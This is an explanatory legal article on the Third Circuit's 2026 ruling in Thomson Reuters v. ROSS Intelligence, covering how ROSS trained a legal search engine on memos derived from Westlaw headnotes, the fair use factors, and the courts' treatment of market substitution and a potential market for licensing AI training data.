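# How the Third Circuit recognized a licensing market for AI training data in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS

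## The dispute, the ruling and the fair use test

*Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence* is a US copyright case about ROSS's use of editorial summaries published by Thomson Reuters to train an AI legal search engine. On September 29, 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, ruled for Thomson Reuters. Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, held for a three-judge panel that the summaries are original enough for copyright and that ROSS's use of them was not fair use. Fair use is a defense that permits some copying without a license. Courts judge it by four factors listed in section 107 of the Copyright Act. The fourth is how the copying affects the market for the copied work.

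No US appeals court had previously ruled on fair use in AI training, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026), and authors, news outlets and music labels have filed dozens of suits that involve the same defense. The ruling on market harm is the part most likely to matter to them. The court credited harm to Thomson Reuters's own research service, Westlaw, which ROSS meant to replace, and to a potential market for licensing content as AI training data. Few AI developers set out to replace the works they train on, but almost any copyright owner can say that a developer should have paid for a training license. A rule that counts the lost fee as harm could therefore apply even where no customer switched products. The panel specified that it was not deciding a case about generative AI, which produces new text, images or other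 content. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers still expect litigants to test the panel's reasoning in such cases almost immediately.

### Westlaw, the headnotes and ROSS

Westlaw is Thomson Reuters's online legal research service. Nobody owns the judicial opinions on it, and Thomson Reuters claims no copyright in them. Its editorial staff sort the opinions by legal topic under a scheme called the Key Number System and write headnotes, which are short summaries of individual points of law in an opinion. The headnotes appear above the opinion, and clicking one takes the reader to the passage it summarizes.

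Montgomery-Reeves describes the editors' precise guidelines at some length because ROSS disputed that the editors' work was original. Editors should keep a headnote to 800 characters where possible. They generally follow the court's language, but each headnote must make sense to a reader who has not seen the opinion. Thomson Reuters had itself already used the headnotes as training data for WestSearch Plus, an AI search function in Westlaw.

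Three computer science students at the University of Toronto entered an IBM competition with the idea of using IBM's Watson computer to answer legal research questions without keyword searches. They then founded ROSS to develop it. The company's product took a question in plain language and returned passages from a bank of about ten million judicial opinions, without generating any text of its own.

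ROSS first asked Thomson Reuters for a license to train on Westlaw content, but Thomson Reuters declined, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not Fair Use*. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts a footnote in which the appeals court described three other attempts to get access. ROSS tried to enter Westlaw with the credentials of a law-firm investor, after hearing that this would violate Westlaw's terms. One employee asked about an account while pretending to be a solo practitioner, and another logged in as a student without disclosing his job at a rival company. The court did not decide how much good faith still matters in fair use, but said that to the extent it does, this conduct weighed against ROSS.

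### How the headnotes became training data

ROSS had ten million judicial opinions, but nobody had paired passages from them with questions or marked how well each passage answered. A program of this kind needs many such pairs to learn which sorts of passage answer which sorts of question. ROSS hired LegalEase Solutions to make them, and LegalEase and its subcontractor, Morae Global, wrote about 25,000 memos.

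Each memo posed one legal question, followed by four to six passages from judicial opinions. The writers graded a passage "great" if it answered the question completely, "good" if it mostly did, "topical" if it somewhat did and "irrelevant" if it did not answer it at all. Every memo had to include at least one passage of each grade. The writers based their questions on thousands of Westlaw headnotes, which gave them "an easy way" to frame a question, according to one document in the record. The great passage was most often the one Westlaw had linked to the same headnote, which also saved the writers from searching for the best answer.

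An invented example may help. None of this text comes from Westlaw, from ROSS's memos or from a real case.

- Invented opinion passage: "Having let the rooms to another in April, Harlan cannot now look to Pruitt for the summer's rent."
- Invented headnote: A landlord who relets premises after a tenant's surrender may not recover from the former tenant rent accruing after the reletting.
- Invented memo question: May a landlord who relets premises after a tenant's surrender recover from the former tenant rent accruing after the reletting?
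- Invented answer, graded great: the passage about Harlan and Pruitt.
- Invented answer, graded good: "Reletting ordinarily reduces what the first tenant owes."
- Invented answer, graded topical: "A tenant surrenders a lease by returning possession with the landlord's consent."
- Invented answer, graded irrelevant: "Counsel filed the notice of appeal a day late."

The question here is the headnote with its word order changed. It shares a meaning with the opinion and almost none of its words.

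The memos were then converted into a machine-readable format, which Ropes & Gray's *Does Training an AI Model Using Copyrighted Works Infringe the Owner's Copyright* (2025) describes as numerical data about the relationships among legal words. ROSS trained its program on that data to rank passages by how well they responded to a question. Much of ROSS's defense rested on the fact that lawyers who used the finished search engine saw only text from public opinions, never a headnote.

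### From 2,830 headnotes to 2,243

To prove infringement, Thomson Reuters had to show that it owned a valid copyright, that ROSS actually copied the work, and that the copy was substantially similar to it. Judge Stephanos Bibas, who heard the case in the trial court, set out those elements in a 2025 opinion (reproduced by FindLaw). Thomson Reuters accused ROSS of copying thousands of headnotes but asked for summary judgment on only 2,830 of them. A court may grant summary judgment, which is a ruling without trial, when no material fact is in real dispute. According to the District of Delaware's *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH et al v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2023), Thomson Reuters chose those headnotes because, it said, ROSS's own expert had admitted the copying. The expert had said that the memo questions closely resembled the text of these headnotes and differed significantly from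 that of the opinions.

Besides relying on the expert, Judge Bibas went through the batch himself, comparing each memo question with the headnote and the opinion. He included the opinion because headnotes often follow the court's language. Where all three texts read alike, the memo writer could have worked from the opinion, which anyone may copy. The judge saw strong circumstantial evidence of copying where the question looked "more like a headnote than it does like the underlying judicial opinion" (quoted in Frankfurt Kurnit's *Court Rules That Developer's Use of Copyrighted Material to Train AI Is*). For 2,243 headnotes, he found the evidence so one-sided that no reasonable juror could decide otherwise. The remaining 587, about a fifth of the batch, did not meet that standard. He also found substantial similarity without an expert's help, reasoning that as a lawyer and judge he was an ordinary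 user of headnotes.

ROSS also raised the merger doctrine, under which copyright does not protect wording if there is hardly any other way to express the underlying idea. Judge Bibas answered that there are many ways to express a point of law. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) says in its subtitle that the appeals court "gets merger wrong".

The 2,243 headnotes are only part of the dispute. Judge Bibas left thousands more for trial, along with questions about the Key Number System and other editorial content. LegalEase had also sent ROSS a list of 91 topics from the Key Number System. ROSS considered the list when it drew up 38 topics for an experimental project, which it later dropped. LegalEase also sent 500 opinions with Westlaw's annotations, and ROSS says it did nothing with them. On appeal, ROSS did not contest that LegalEase and Morae Global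 had copied headnotes, or that it was responsible for what they did, so the appeals court had to decide originality and fair use.

### From the lawsuit to the appeal

Thomson Reuters sued ROSS in the federal district court in Delaware in May 2020. ROSS closed its platform the following year, citing the cost of the litigation, so the product has been off the market for most of the case.

Judge Bibas sits on the Third Circuit but heard the case in the district court by designation, a temporary assignment. In September 2023 he largely denied both sides' motions for summary judgment and left originality and fair use to a jury. Two days before the trial, he postponed it and invited the parties to brief the questions again, according to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted* (2026). Bibas (2025) wrote at the start of his new opinion, issued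 on February 11, 2025, that "a wise man knows when he is wrong," and he reversed himself on nearly every issue.

Judge Bibas reversed himself because he changed his view of whether a jury had to decide fair use. In 2023 he thought disputed facts prevented him from ruling, above all on whether ROSS's training had a new purpose. By 2025, as Jenner & Block explain, he had concluded that the parties' real disagreement was about how the law applied to the facts, rather than what had happened or what anyone had intended or predicted. A judge can settle that kind of disagreement without a jury.

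At the parties' request, the judge certified the case for an interlocutory appeal, which is an appeal before the trial court has finished. He called the controlling law "unclear" and the questions "novel and difficult". The two questions were whether the headnotes and the Key Number System are original as a matter of law, and whether ROSS's use of the headnotes was fair. The appeals court declined to address the Key Number System because ROSS never argued that point in its briefs.

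Judges Restrepo, Montgomery-Reeves and Bove heard argument on June 11, 2026. ROSS's lawyer, Mark Davies, had framed the fair use question in a written summary as one about "internal use" of the headnotes in training memos (quoted from the docket in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*). In court, he first argued that the Third Circuit's April 2026 decision in *ASTM v. UpCodes*, a case about posting building standards online, required the judges to reverse at once (Third Circuit, 2026, transcript). The judges were more interested in ROSS's product and spent much of the session on whether it was a market substitute for Westlaw and whether the use was transformative, as *US Third Circuit zeroes in on fair use, not copyrightability* reported that day (Ritti and Whitford, 2026). When Judge Bove asked why the product was anything more than "a different type of legal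 search engine", Davies replied that ROSS had taught a machine to think like a lawyer.

The court filed its decision under seal on September 29 and released it the next day. ROSS has since asked the full court to rehear the case, according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*.

### The four factors

Fair use excuses copying that would otherwise infringe copyright. Courts weigh its four factors together rather than counting how many favor each side, and some factors usually matter more than others.

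The first factor is "the purpose and character of the use". Courts ask whether the copying was commercial and whether it was transformative, meaning that it had a new purpose or character. Since the Supreme Court's 2023 *Warhol* decision, courts must weigh the two against each other, so a commercial copier needs a larger difference in purpose. Judge Bibas counted this factor against ROSS because ROSS had used the headnotes to build a research tool that would compete with Westlaw.

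The second factor is "the nature of the copyrighted work". Copying from a novel is harder to justify as fair use than copying from a factual work, and whether the owner has published the work can also matter. In the district court, Judge Bibas found that this factor favored ROSS because writing headnotes takes some creativity, but less than writing a novel.

The third factor is how much of the work the copier took, relative to the whole. Judge Bibas found that this factor also favored ROSS. He reasoned that the relevant amount was what ROSS had made available to the public, which included no headnotes.

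The fourth factor concerns the effect of the copying on "the potential market for or value of the copyrighted work". The simplest harm is substitution, in which customers take the copier's product in place of the original. The factor also covers harm to potential markets, which the owner has not entered but could enter, such as a market for licenses. In AI cases, the potential market at issue is the training-data market, in which owners license works to developers of AI systems. Judge Bibas found harm both to Westlaw's existing market and to the potential training-data market. He gave more weight to purpose and market effect than to the two factors that favored ROSS, so ROSS lost.

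The appeals court affirmed, though its reasoning differed in one respect. On originality, it held that an editor shows the minimal "creative spark" that copyright requires by deciding which point of law to summarize, which facts and reasoning to include and how to word the result (quoted in TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial*, 2026). According to Brinsa, it left open whether a headnote that repeats a court's words verbatim would qualify, since none of the 2,243 did. On the purpose of the use, the court accepted that training was an intermediate step, which "arguably" made the use slightly different. But Westlaw and ROSS both used headnotes to help researchers find relevant law, so it called the use "minimally transformative, at best". It distinguished the Google Books litigation, where scanning whole libraries had produced a search tool with a purpose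 unlike reading, and the software cases, where programmers had to copy code to reach its unprotected functional parts. ROSS could have written its questions from the ten million opinions it already had. "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying," the court wrote. The nature of the work slightly favored ROSS, because the headnotes were published and largely factual. The amount taken counted against ROSS, because the court found that it had taken more than it needed and that each headnote is a complete work in itself.

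The panel disagreed with Judge Bibas on how to treat the amount taken, and the change could matter to other developers. ROSS had argued that it took only 0.08 percent of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes. That is about 22,400 headnotes, ten times the number in the judgment, so the figure presumably covers everything Thomson Reuters accused it of copying. Judge Bibas measured only what reaches the public, so under his approach this factor favors a developer whose system never displays its training material. Under the panel's approach, which asks what the developer needed to take, even that developer has to explain why it used those works when free material was available.

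## Deciding whether the AI product replaces the original

To decide whether a product takes customers from a copyrighted work, a court must first identify what those customers are buying. That was harder than usual here because Thomson Reuters doesn't sell headnotes separately. Lawyers get them with the opinions and search tools in a Westlaw subscription. ROSS's customers subscribed to a search engine and never saw a headnote. ROSS took nothing from the relevant market if that market is headnotes, but was by its own account a rival if it is legal research platforms.

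### Headnotes or research platforms

ROSS argued that the relevant market was the one for headnotes, because section 107 refers to the effect of "the use" and ROSS had used only headnotes. The training memos did not copy Westlaw as a whole, so ROSS considered sales of Westlaw subscriptions irrelevant. It cited *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose*, the Supreme Court's 1994 decision on 2 Live Crew's rap parody of the song "Oh, Pretty Woman". The parody had sold as part of a collection of rap songs, and the Court thought this revealed very little about the parody's effect on the market for a rap version of the original. ROSS concluded that courts should consider demand for the material copied and ignore the larger product that contains it.

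ROSS then argued that nobody buys headnotes. Thomson Reuters does not sell them separately, ROSS never offered copies to the public, and the training memos never went on sale. When ROSS brought antitrust claims earlier in the case, Thomson Reuters answered that "no consumer has ever sought to purchase a separate" legal search tool. ROSS quoted that answer and said Thomson Reuters could not now take the opposite position. The quotation probably helps ROSS less than it hoped, because if nobody wants a search tool apart from the database it searches, customers are choosing between whole platforms, as Thomson Reuters argued.

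The Foundation for American Innovation (2025), a technology policy nonprofit that filed a brief supporting ROSS, gave a stronger reason for defining the market as headnotes. Copyright protects original expression but not ideas, facts or methods. The Foundation argued that the only relevant market is therefore one in which people pay for the expression, either to read headnote text or to republish it under license. Searching, ranking and spotting legal issues are methods, so a court that treats all of legal research as the protected market gives the owner of the headnotes a claim over those methods too.

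The Foundation also objected that recognizing a platform market confuses competition between products with the sale of permissions to republish, and counts the same rivalry against the defendant under both the first and fourth factors. The objection about permissions seems overstated, because substitution has always covered lost customers as well as lost permissions, and the Foundation itself listed substitution among the harms that courts credit. The objection about double counting is stronger, because the similarity of purpose that the panel held against ROSS under the first factor is also much of what makes the two products rivals under the fourth.

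Thomson Reuters gave two answers in its *Page Proof Brief for Plaintiffs-Appellees* (2025). First, the fourth factor concerns the market for the copyrighted work, and the work the company had registered was Westlaw, including the headnotes. Second, customers pay for headnotes by subscribing to Westlaw. The company compared this to *A&M Records v. Napster*, a music case in which people copied individual songs but the appeals court looked at the effect on sales of the CDs that contained them.

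The comparison with CDs is the better answer because it relies on how customers pay for the material, which is a fact about the market. An owner decides what to put on a registration form, and a publisher should not gain an enormous market by registering one enormous database. Supporters of Thomson Reuters worried that if the market is defined as only what the defendant took, someone who copies a few scenes of a film can always reply that nobody sells a few scenes. They also noted that Westlaw originally contained only headnotes and added the full text of opinions several years later. So there was once something close to a market for headnotes, even if nobody has bought them on their own for decades.

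Thomson Reuters pointed out that ROSS was inconsistent about which work was at issue. ROSS measured the amount it had copied against all of Westlaw, but argued on market harm that Westlaw was not the work at issue. The panel made the opposite switch. It treated each headnote as a complete work when it considered the amount taken, then credited harm to Westlaw as a whole. The panel's two positions can be reconciled, since a publisher may sell a small work only as part of a large product. A defendant may still feel unfairly treated when the court uses a different unit for each factor and both choices count against it.

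Both courts sided with Thomson Reuters on the market. Judge Bibas thought the original market was obviously the one for legal research platforms, and the panel credited harm to Westlaw itself. At the June argument, the judges had already turned immediately to the effect on Westlaw's market, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Hammer Ross Over Westlaw Rivalry in AI Copyright Case*. In the introduction to the panel's opinion, Montgomery-Reeves wrote that ROSS "aspired to be a direct competitor".

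The choice of market largely decides this part of the fourth factor. Any canceled Westlaw subscription could count as harm in a market for legal research platforms, but not in a market for headnotes, because ROSS gave customers no headnotes to read in place of Westlaw's. Still, the Foundation for American Innovation accepted that ROSS would have lost on this factor if its tool had given users a competing set of labeled summaries or legal topics, even in somewhat different words. A legal AI product that writes its own case summaries could therefore face a substitution claim even under the headnote definition, which ROSS preferred.

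### What the evidence of competition proves

In 2023, Judge Bibas left the fourth factor to a jury partly because he doubted whether ROSS truly competed with Westlaw, according to Frankfurt Kurnit. By 2025 he was convinced that ROSS's product directly threatened Westlaw. Most of the evidence came from ROSS's own advertising, documents and executives.

In one advertisement, which Thomson Reuters reproduced in its brief, ROSS asked "ROSS or Westlaw?" and listed five points about each. ROSS said Westlaw's customers were stuck in long contracts with complicated plans and extra charges, and had to filter the thousands of cases its search engine returned. For its own product, ROSS promised a monthly contract, full access from $69 a month, relevant cases first, the ability to ask questions in plain language, and a modern design.

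The ad is good evidence that ROSS saw Westlaw's subscribers as its likely customers, but it cannot show whether any of them responded. Some of its selling points also have little to do with copyright, since ROSS could have offered a monthly contract, a low price and a better-looking website without copying anything. Only the promises about relevant cases and plain-language questions concern what the program learned from the memos, so a lawyer who signed up for the low price would not have left Westlaw because of the headnotes.

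ROSS also set its prices "in line with" Westlaw's, according to a document that Montgomery-Reeves quotes. This suggests that the two companies wanted the same part of a law firm's budget, and it makes a small firm less likely to pay for both. But similarly priced products can be complements, and a large firm might well have kept Westlaw for its editorial material and used ROSS for quick questions. Price cuts or lost renewals at Westlaw after ROSS arrived would be much stronger evidence that customers treated ROSS as a replacement.

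ROSS's executives hoped that their product would substitute for Westlaw. According to Thomson Reuters, Andrew Arruda, one of the founders, hoped that law firms would stop using Westlaw and start using ROSS. Thomson Reuters also noted that ROSS's own appeal brief had called the company a competitor, so ROSS could hardly deny that it had set out to compete. But intentions bear more directly on the purpose of the copying than on its effect. Executives usually know what their customers would otherwise buy, so their hopes are some evidence of that effect. However, start-up founders routinely hope to displace the market leader, and most of them fail.

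The most direct evidence is that some law firms switched from Westlaw to ROSS, which Montgomery-Reeves lists among the facts of the case. Thomson Reuters wrote in its brief that the copying "resulted in real-world market substitution" and cited testimony from Arruda and a second witness, whom its lawyers had asked about customers who canceled Westlaw for ROSS. Their answers are redacted in the public version. It is fair to conclude that ROSS took some customers, but neither Montgomery-Reeves's account nor the public brief gives the number of firms or the value of their subscriptions.

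The switching also doesn't show why the firms left. ROSS entered the legal research market in 2015, before it had the memos made, so an early customer may have chosen a product built without the headnotes. Suppose fifty firms canceled Westlaw for ROSS. Ten left before ROSS had trained on the memos, another twenty-five wanted the lower price or the monthly contract, and the remaining fifteen wanted the better search results. Only the fees from those fifteen could count as a loss from the copying, and only if the firms would have stayed with Westlaw had ROSS trained on questions that its own writers drafted from the opinions.

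Courts do not usually require this kind of accounting. Under *Campbell*, a court considers what would happen if conduct like the defendant's became unrestricted and widespread. By that standard, a handful of lost customers may be enough. If any start-up could use Westlaw's headnotes to build a cheaper alternative, Westlaw would very likely lose some subscribers. How much the missing figures matter depends on which side has to prove harm, which the parties also disputed.

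### Lost sales and lawful competition

ROSS's main objection does not depend on how many sales Westlaw lost. ROSS argued that any lost sales went to a search engine that showed no headnotes and infringed no copyright, and that copyright does not protect a company from competition. A historian who loses readers to a better book about the same war has no claim against its author. The Foundation for American Innovation made the same point, arguing that ROSS increased competition in search methods and did not reduce demand for the text of the headnotes.

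The Foundation's brief uses two hiking apps to discuss the purpose of copying, but the example also helps here. One app extracts trail coordinates from published guidebooks and shows users only the trails. The other also republishes the guidebooks' descriptions and rankings. The guidebooks may lose some buyers to either app. But the first app draws them away with facts, which anyone may supply, while the second also lets them read the author's prose without paying for it. On this view, ROSS resembles the app that shows only the trails.

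ROSS relied on cases in which courts excused copying by a competitor. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), Accolade wanted to sell games for Sega's Genesis console without a license, so it copied and took apart the code in Sega's games to learn what the console required. It then wrote its own games, which did not contain Sega's protected code. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the copying was fair use, although the new games competed with Sega's. The competition was fairly mild, since someone who bought an Accolade game might easily buy a Sega game too. A law firm that pays for one research platform has much less reason to pay for another.

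On that point, *Sony v. Connectix* (2000) is a better precedent for ROSS. Connectix copied the internal software of Sony's PlayStation while developing a program that let people play PlayStation games on a computer, so its buyers might not need the console. The Ninth Circuit accepted that Sony could lose money this way but still found fair use, because copyright did not give Sony a monopoly over the machines that play its games. An owner therefore can't defeat fair use just by showing that a defendant copied its work and then took its customers.

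In both cases, however, the programmers had no other practical way to reach the unprotected parts of the code. If the court had counted lost sales as harm in that situation, Sega could have used its copyright to control who made games for the Genesis. ROSS, by contrast, could have paid people to write questions from the opinions it already had. LexisNexis, which competes with Westlaw, writes its own headnotes. Competitors can therefore still enter the market by doing their own work, even if the copyright is enforced against ROSS.

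The Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Google v. Oracle* is harder to apply here. Google copied the part of the Java programming language that programmers use to call up ready-made functions into its Android phone software, but wrote its own code to perform those functions. The Court held that the copying was fair use, partly because programmers had already put work into learning the commands. ROSS had a stronger case than Google in one respect, since Android contained the copied lines and ROSS's product contained no headnotes. ROSS also read the decision to mean that even obvious competition carries little weight, because Google and Oracle were competitors.

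Thomson Reuters replied that the Court had taken the phone market seriously, relying on evidence that Sun, the company that created Java, was poorly positioned to succeed in mobile phones. Oracle, which later acquired Sun, therefore could not easily blame Google's copying for the loss of sales that Sun was unlikely to make. Thomson Reuters, by contrast, was already selling Westlaw to the lawyers ROSS wanted as customers. Westlaw had offered natural-language search across the whole platform since 2010. In 2018 Thomson Reuters launched WestSearch Plus, which let users ask a question and retrieve answers from relevant cases, much like the product ROSS sold. On lost sales, *Oracle* therefore seems to favor Thomson Reuters.

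ROSS also relied on the Court's concern in *Oracle* that a copyright owner could hold "a lock limiting the future creativity of new programs". It said that Thomson Reuters was using its headnotes as such a lock by refusing to license them to competitors. The comparison is weak. Programmers who had learned Java's commands could use that skill on a new platform only if it had the same commands, but people can search judicial opinions without Westlaw's wording.

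These distinctions show why the precedents do not protect ROSS, but they do not answer its objection about causation. Thomson Reuters addressed it by looking at how ROSS had built its product. The platform was "built on infringing content", so it did not matter whether that content appeared in the results. On this account, the headnotes improved the program's rankings, and better rankings helped persuade lawyers to cancel Westlaw.

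Thomson Reuters also argued that the copying made the headnotes less valuable even before any customer left, because ROSS took away its advantage of having better training material than anyone else. It had been using the headnotes to train its own AI and had chosen not to let competitors do the same. This argument does not depend on what ROSS's users saw. But almost any owner could make it about almost any unlicensed use, so it is weak unless the owner can show that exclusivity was worth something. Thomson Reuters could at least point to a product it had trained on the headnotes.

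To distinguish *Sega*, Thomson Reuters stressed that ROSS could have written its training questions without the headnotes. But the easier it was to do without the headnotes, the less the copying explains Westlaw's lost customers, because if ROSS could have built an equally good search engine that way, the same law firms could have left Westlaw for a lawful rival. ROSS's position has a similar problem. It told the court that the wording of the headnotes was "fundamentally fungible" for its training, which suggests both that the copying did not hurt Westlaw and that ROSS had no need to copy.

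Thomson Reuters can overcome this difficulty if the copying made ROSS's product earlier, cheaper or better than it would otherwise have been. That seems likely, because the headnotes saved the memo writers so much work. Without that help, a start-up might have launched its trained search engine a year or two later, or with a fraction of the examples, and Westlaw would have kept some of its customers for longer. But this is an inference, because nobody built that version of the product. The most useful evidence would be a comparison between ROSS's program and the same program trained on independently written questions, along with records of when and why each firm left Westlaw. An owner bringing a similar case against an AI developer would benefit from collecting both.

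Direct competition may still distinguish this case from earlier ones in which courts allowed copying by machines. Within hours of Judge Bibas's ruling, Sag (2025) argued in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* that the judge had confused the first factor with the fourth. Sag saw no obvious way to distinguish training on the memos from the copying behind search engines and plagiarism detection software. He wrote that the real distinction, "if there is one", was that ROSS had used Westlaw's product to create a direct competitor. He thought the ruling might therefore be good for generative AI companies in cases such as the *New York Times* suit against OpenAI, where the competition is less direct.

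## Deciding whether copying harmed a potential market for training data

Thomson Reuters also claimed that it lost licensing revenue, whether or not any law firm canceled Westlaw. The company argued that ROSS should have paid for a license to train on headnotes, and that nobody will buy a license if developers can train for free. Causation is easier to show for this claim than for the claim about lost customers, because the market is for licenses to do what ROSS did. That direct connection seems to have interested Judge Bove. At the June argument, he told Dale Cendali, the lawyer for Thomson Reuters, that competition between the products seemed "a little disconnected from the use that we're talking about". He said this was why he had been asking about a market for AI training, according to the Third Circuit's *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* (2026) transcript.

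The licensing claim is weak because there was hardly any market to harm. Cendali named no developer that had bought a license to train on headnotes. The only prospective buyer she identified was ROSS, and Thomson Reuters had refused it a license.

### When an unopened market counts

The fourth factor covers potential markets, so a court can find harm before the owner has made a sale. In *Campbell*, the case about the 2 Live Crew parody, the Supreme Court limited these to the markets that creators "would in general develop or license others to develop". Because of the words "in general", the test depends on what owners of that kind of work usually do, whatever this owner has done so far. A novelist who has never sold film rights can still claim market harm from an unlicensed film, because novelists commonly sell film rights when someone offers to buy them.

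To apply this to training data, a court first identifies what the developer did with the work and who else might pay to do the same. It then asks whether owners of such material would ordinarily sell permission, and what would happen to those sales if everyone could copy freely. It also has to decide whether the use is one that an owner may charge for at all, since nobody needs a license for a fair use. (That is where the objection that the whole argument is circular comes in.)

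A potential licensing market can lose value before any licenses are sold. Suppose four start-ups would each pay $300,000 to train on a publisher's summaries, but the publisher has not yet offered a license. If one start-up copies the summaries without permission, the publisher loses at most $300,000, and perhaps nothing if it would never have sold to that company. But under the fourth factor, courts consider what would happen if everyone in the copier's position did the same. All four start-ups would then copy the summaries, and the publisher would lose the chance to earn $1.2 million, even though it would have no canceled contracts to show a court.

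The example assumes four willing buyers and a publisher willing to sell to them. If either assumption is false, there would be no $1.2 million even without any copying. The parties in ROSS disagreed about both assumptions.

### How the finding changed between 2023 and 2026

In 2023 Judge Bibas left this question to a jury, partly because he was unsure whether Thomson Reuters intended to license its headnotes for AI training, according to Frankfurt Kurnit. If the company would never have sold such licenses, a jury might well have concluded that ROSS's copying cost it no fees. Judges also usually leave questions about a company's intentions to juries when the evidence conflicts.

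By February 2025, Bibas no longer thought it mattered whether Thomson Reuters had used the data to train its own search tools, because "the effect on a potential market for AI training data is enough" (quoted in Sag's commentary on the ruling). He considered it obvious that this potential market existed. Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025) explains that he also held the lack of evidence against ROSS, which had not shown that a market for training data was impossible. Which side should bear this burden of proof is a separate dispute, but placing it on ROSS had a large effect here, because it is very hard to prove that nobody would ever buy something.

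So the judge went from asking what Thomson Reuters planned to do to asking what somebody in its position could sell. The new question is closer to the test in *Campbell*, which refers to creators in general, and it sets a standard that an owner can meet much more easily. Almost any large collection of text is useful for training something, and under the 2025 approach the owner did not have to show a price list, an offer or even an internal plan.

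When Judge Bibas wrote that the effect on a potential market was "enough," he was explaining why Thomson Reuters did not also have to prove that it had trained AI on the headnotes itself. People who quote the sentence sometimes read it more broadly, to mean that harm to this market is sufficient by itself to defeat fair use. But he had just found that ROSS meant to build a substitute for Westlaw, and he had already counted the purpose of the copying against ROSS. He therefore did not have to decide whether copying would be fair use if the developer took no customers and cost the owner only a license fee.

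Sag criticized the ruling but conceded that the result on the fourth factor "may not be entirely unreasonable", because ROSS set out to compete with Westlaw. That reason supports the finding on substitution but not the finding on training data, which would apply equally to a developer with no interest in legal research.

In September 2026 the appeals court accepted that the copying harmed both Westlaw and the potential market for licensing training data. Harm to the training-data market had by then gone from a question for a jury to a ground on which Thomson Reuters won as a matter of law.

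The panel's view of ROSS's purpose made this finding harder for ROSS to resist. Its lawyer, Mark Davies, had argued in June that the use was transformative enough to narrow the question under the fourth factor. That argument has some force, because the further a use is from anything the owner does or would sell, the harder it is to describe the missing fee as part of the owner's market. But the panel saw very little transformation in ROSS's use, so the argument could not help ROSS much. Montgomery-Reeves also described the dispute as "no more than an ordinary copyright case". If that is right, an owner can sell permission to train just as it can sell permission to translate or to film, and a court needs no special rule for it.

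Judge Bibas and the panel both considered a case in which ROSS competed directly with Westlaw. In Brinsa's account, Thomson Reuters won the fourth factor because ROSS was building a substitute in Westlaw's market. Neither court has had to decide how much weight the licensing harm would carry if ROSS had not been a competitor.

### Lost fees and lost exclusivity

Cendali told the panel that ROSS had caused three kinds of harm: the loss of customers to a substitute, harm to Thomson Reuters's exclusive use of its own content for AI training, and harm to a potential market for licensing that content to others. Baker Botts, a law firm, lists the same three in its summary of the argument. The claims about exclusivity and licensing both concern training, but they describe different losses and need different evidence.

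A company loses license fees when developers who would have paid for its material take it for free. To show this loss, it needs buyers and must be a plausible seller. A company can also lose exclusivity, which happens when a rival benefits from material the company was keeping for its own products. It can show this loss without any buyers, and its case is stronger if it has always refused to sell.

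An owner therefore cannot earn a fee by licensing its headnotes to a rival and also keep them exclusive. Thomson Reuters could fairly say that the choice between the two belonged to it and that ROSS had taken that choice away, but it could not fairly add the two losses together, at least for the same developer at the same time.

The harm from losing exclusivity also overlaps with lost sales. A legal publisher profits from being the only company to train on its headnotes if that makes its search engine better than its competitors' and lawyers subscribe for that reason. If ROSS's training reduced Westlaw's advantage, Thomson Reuters would lose money through canceled or cheaper subscriptions, which the court was already counting as substitution. Treating lost exclusivity as a separate harm makes sense mainly for an owner that has not yet launched its own AI product and so has no subscriptions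 to lose.

Thomson Reuters had launched its own AI search tool, WestSearch Plus. It was the company's best evidence that headnotes have value as training material, and the judges returned to it several times. When Judge Bove asked about a market for AI training, ROSS's lawyer, Davies, said there was none because "we are the only ones who used headnotes for AI". Judge Bove replied that there seemed to be some evidence that Thomson Reuters had been trying to do similar things. Judge Montgomery-Reeves then asked whether the company had used its headnotes to train WestSearch Plus.

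Davies replied that the only evidence of AI at Westlaw concerned a 2011 algorithm that nobody had updated since, whereas ROSS had used neural networks of the kind behind today's AI systems. He also said that Westlaw's system used headnotes only to reach other headnotes and was "not a method of finding opinions". Judge Montgomery-Reeves told him she did not understand what he was saying, and he repeated the point on rebuttal with a citation to the record.

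The difference between a program that matches a lawyer's question to a headnote and one that matches it to a passage in an opinion is probably real but not very important. Every headnote on Westlaw links to the passage it summarizes, so a lawyer who finds the right headnote can reach the passage in one click. The two programs therefore seem similar for the purpose of deciding whether headnotes are useful for training legal search.

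Cendali said that Thomson Reuters had trained its own AI on headnotes four years before ROSS was founded, which roughly fits the 2011 algorithm that Davies described. WestSearch Plus came out in 2018, after ROSS had entered the market. The earlier work is better evidence against ROSS's claim that it was the only company using headnotes this way, because it predates ROSS. WestSearch Plus is better evidence that the two companies wanted the headnotes for similar products.

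A company that trains its own software on its own material shows that the material works, which a buyer would want to know, but not that anyone would have bought a license or that the company would have sold one. Judge Bibas avoided this problem in 2025 by saying that Thomson Reuters's own use did not matter, so his finding rested on the potential for licensing, not on exclusivity. The panel likewise recognized a potential market for licensing content as training data.

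This theory is the more useful of the two for other copyright owners. Many newspapers and novelists could sell licenses to train AI systems on their work, but few train such systems on it themselves and would lose an advantage if someone else did.

### The refused license

The most awkward fact for both sides was that ROSS had asked for a license and Thomson Reuters had said no.

Thomson Reuters treated the request as proof of demand, because a legal AI company had looked at the headnotes and wanted permission to train on them. Cendali added that other legal research companies working on AI would find the headnotes useful too. On this reading, the refusal was an ordinary business decision about one customer. An owner may turn down one buyer because it dislikes the price, is waiting for a better offer or competes with the buyer, and there is still a market for everyone else.

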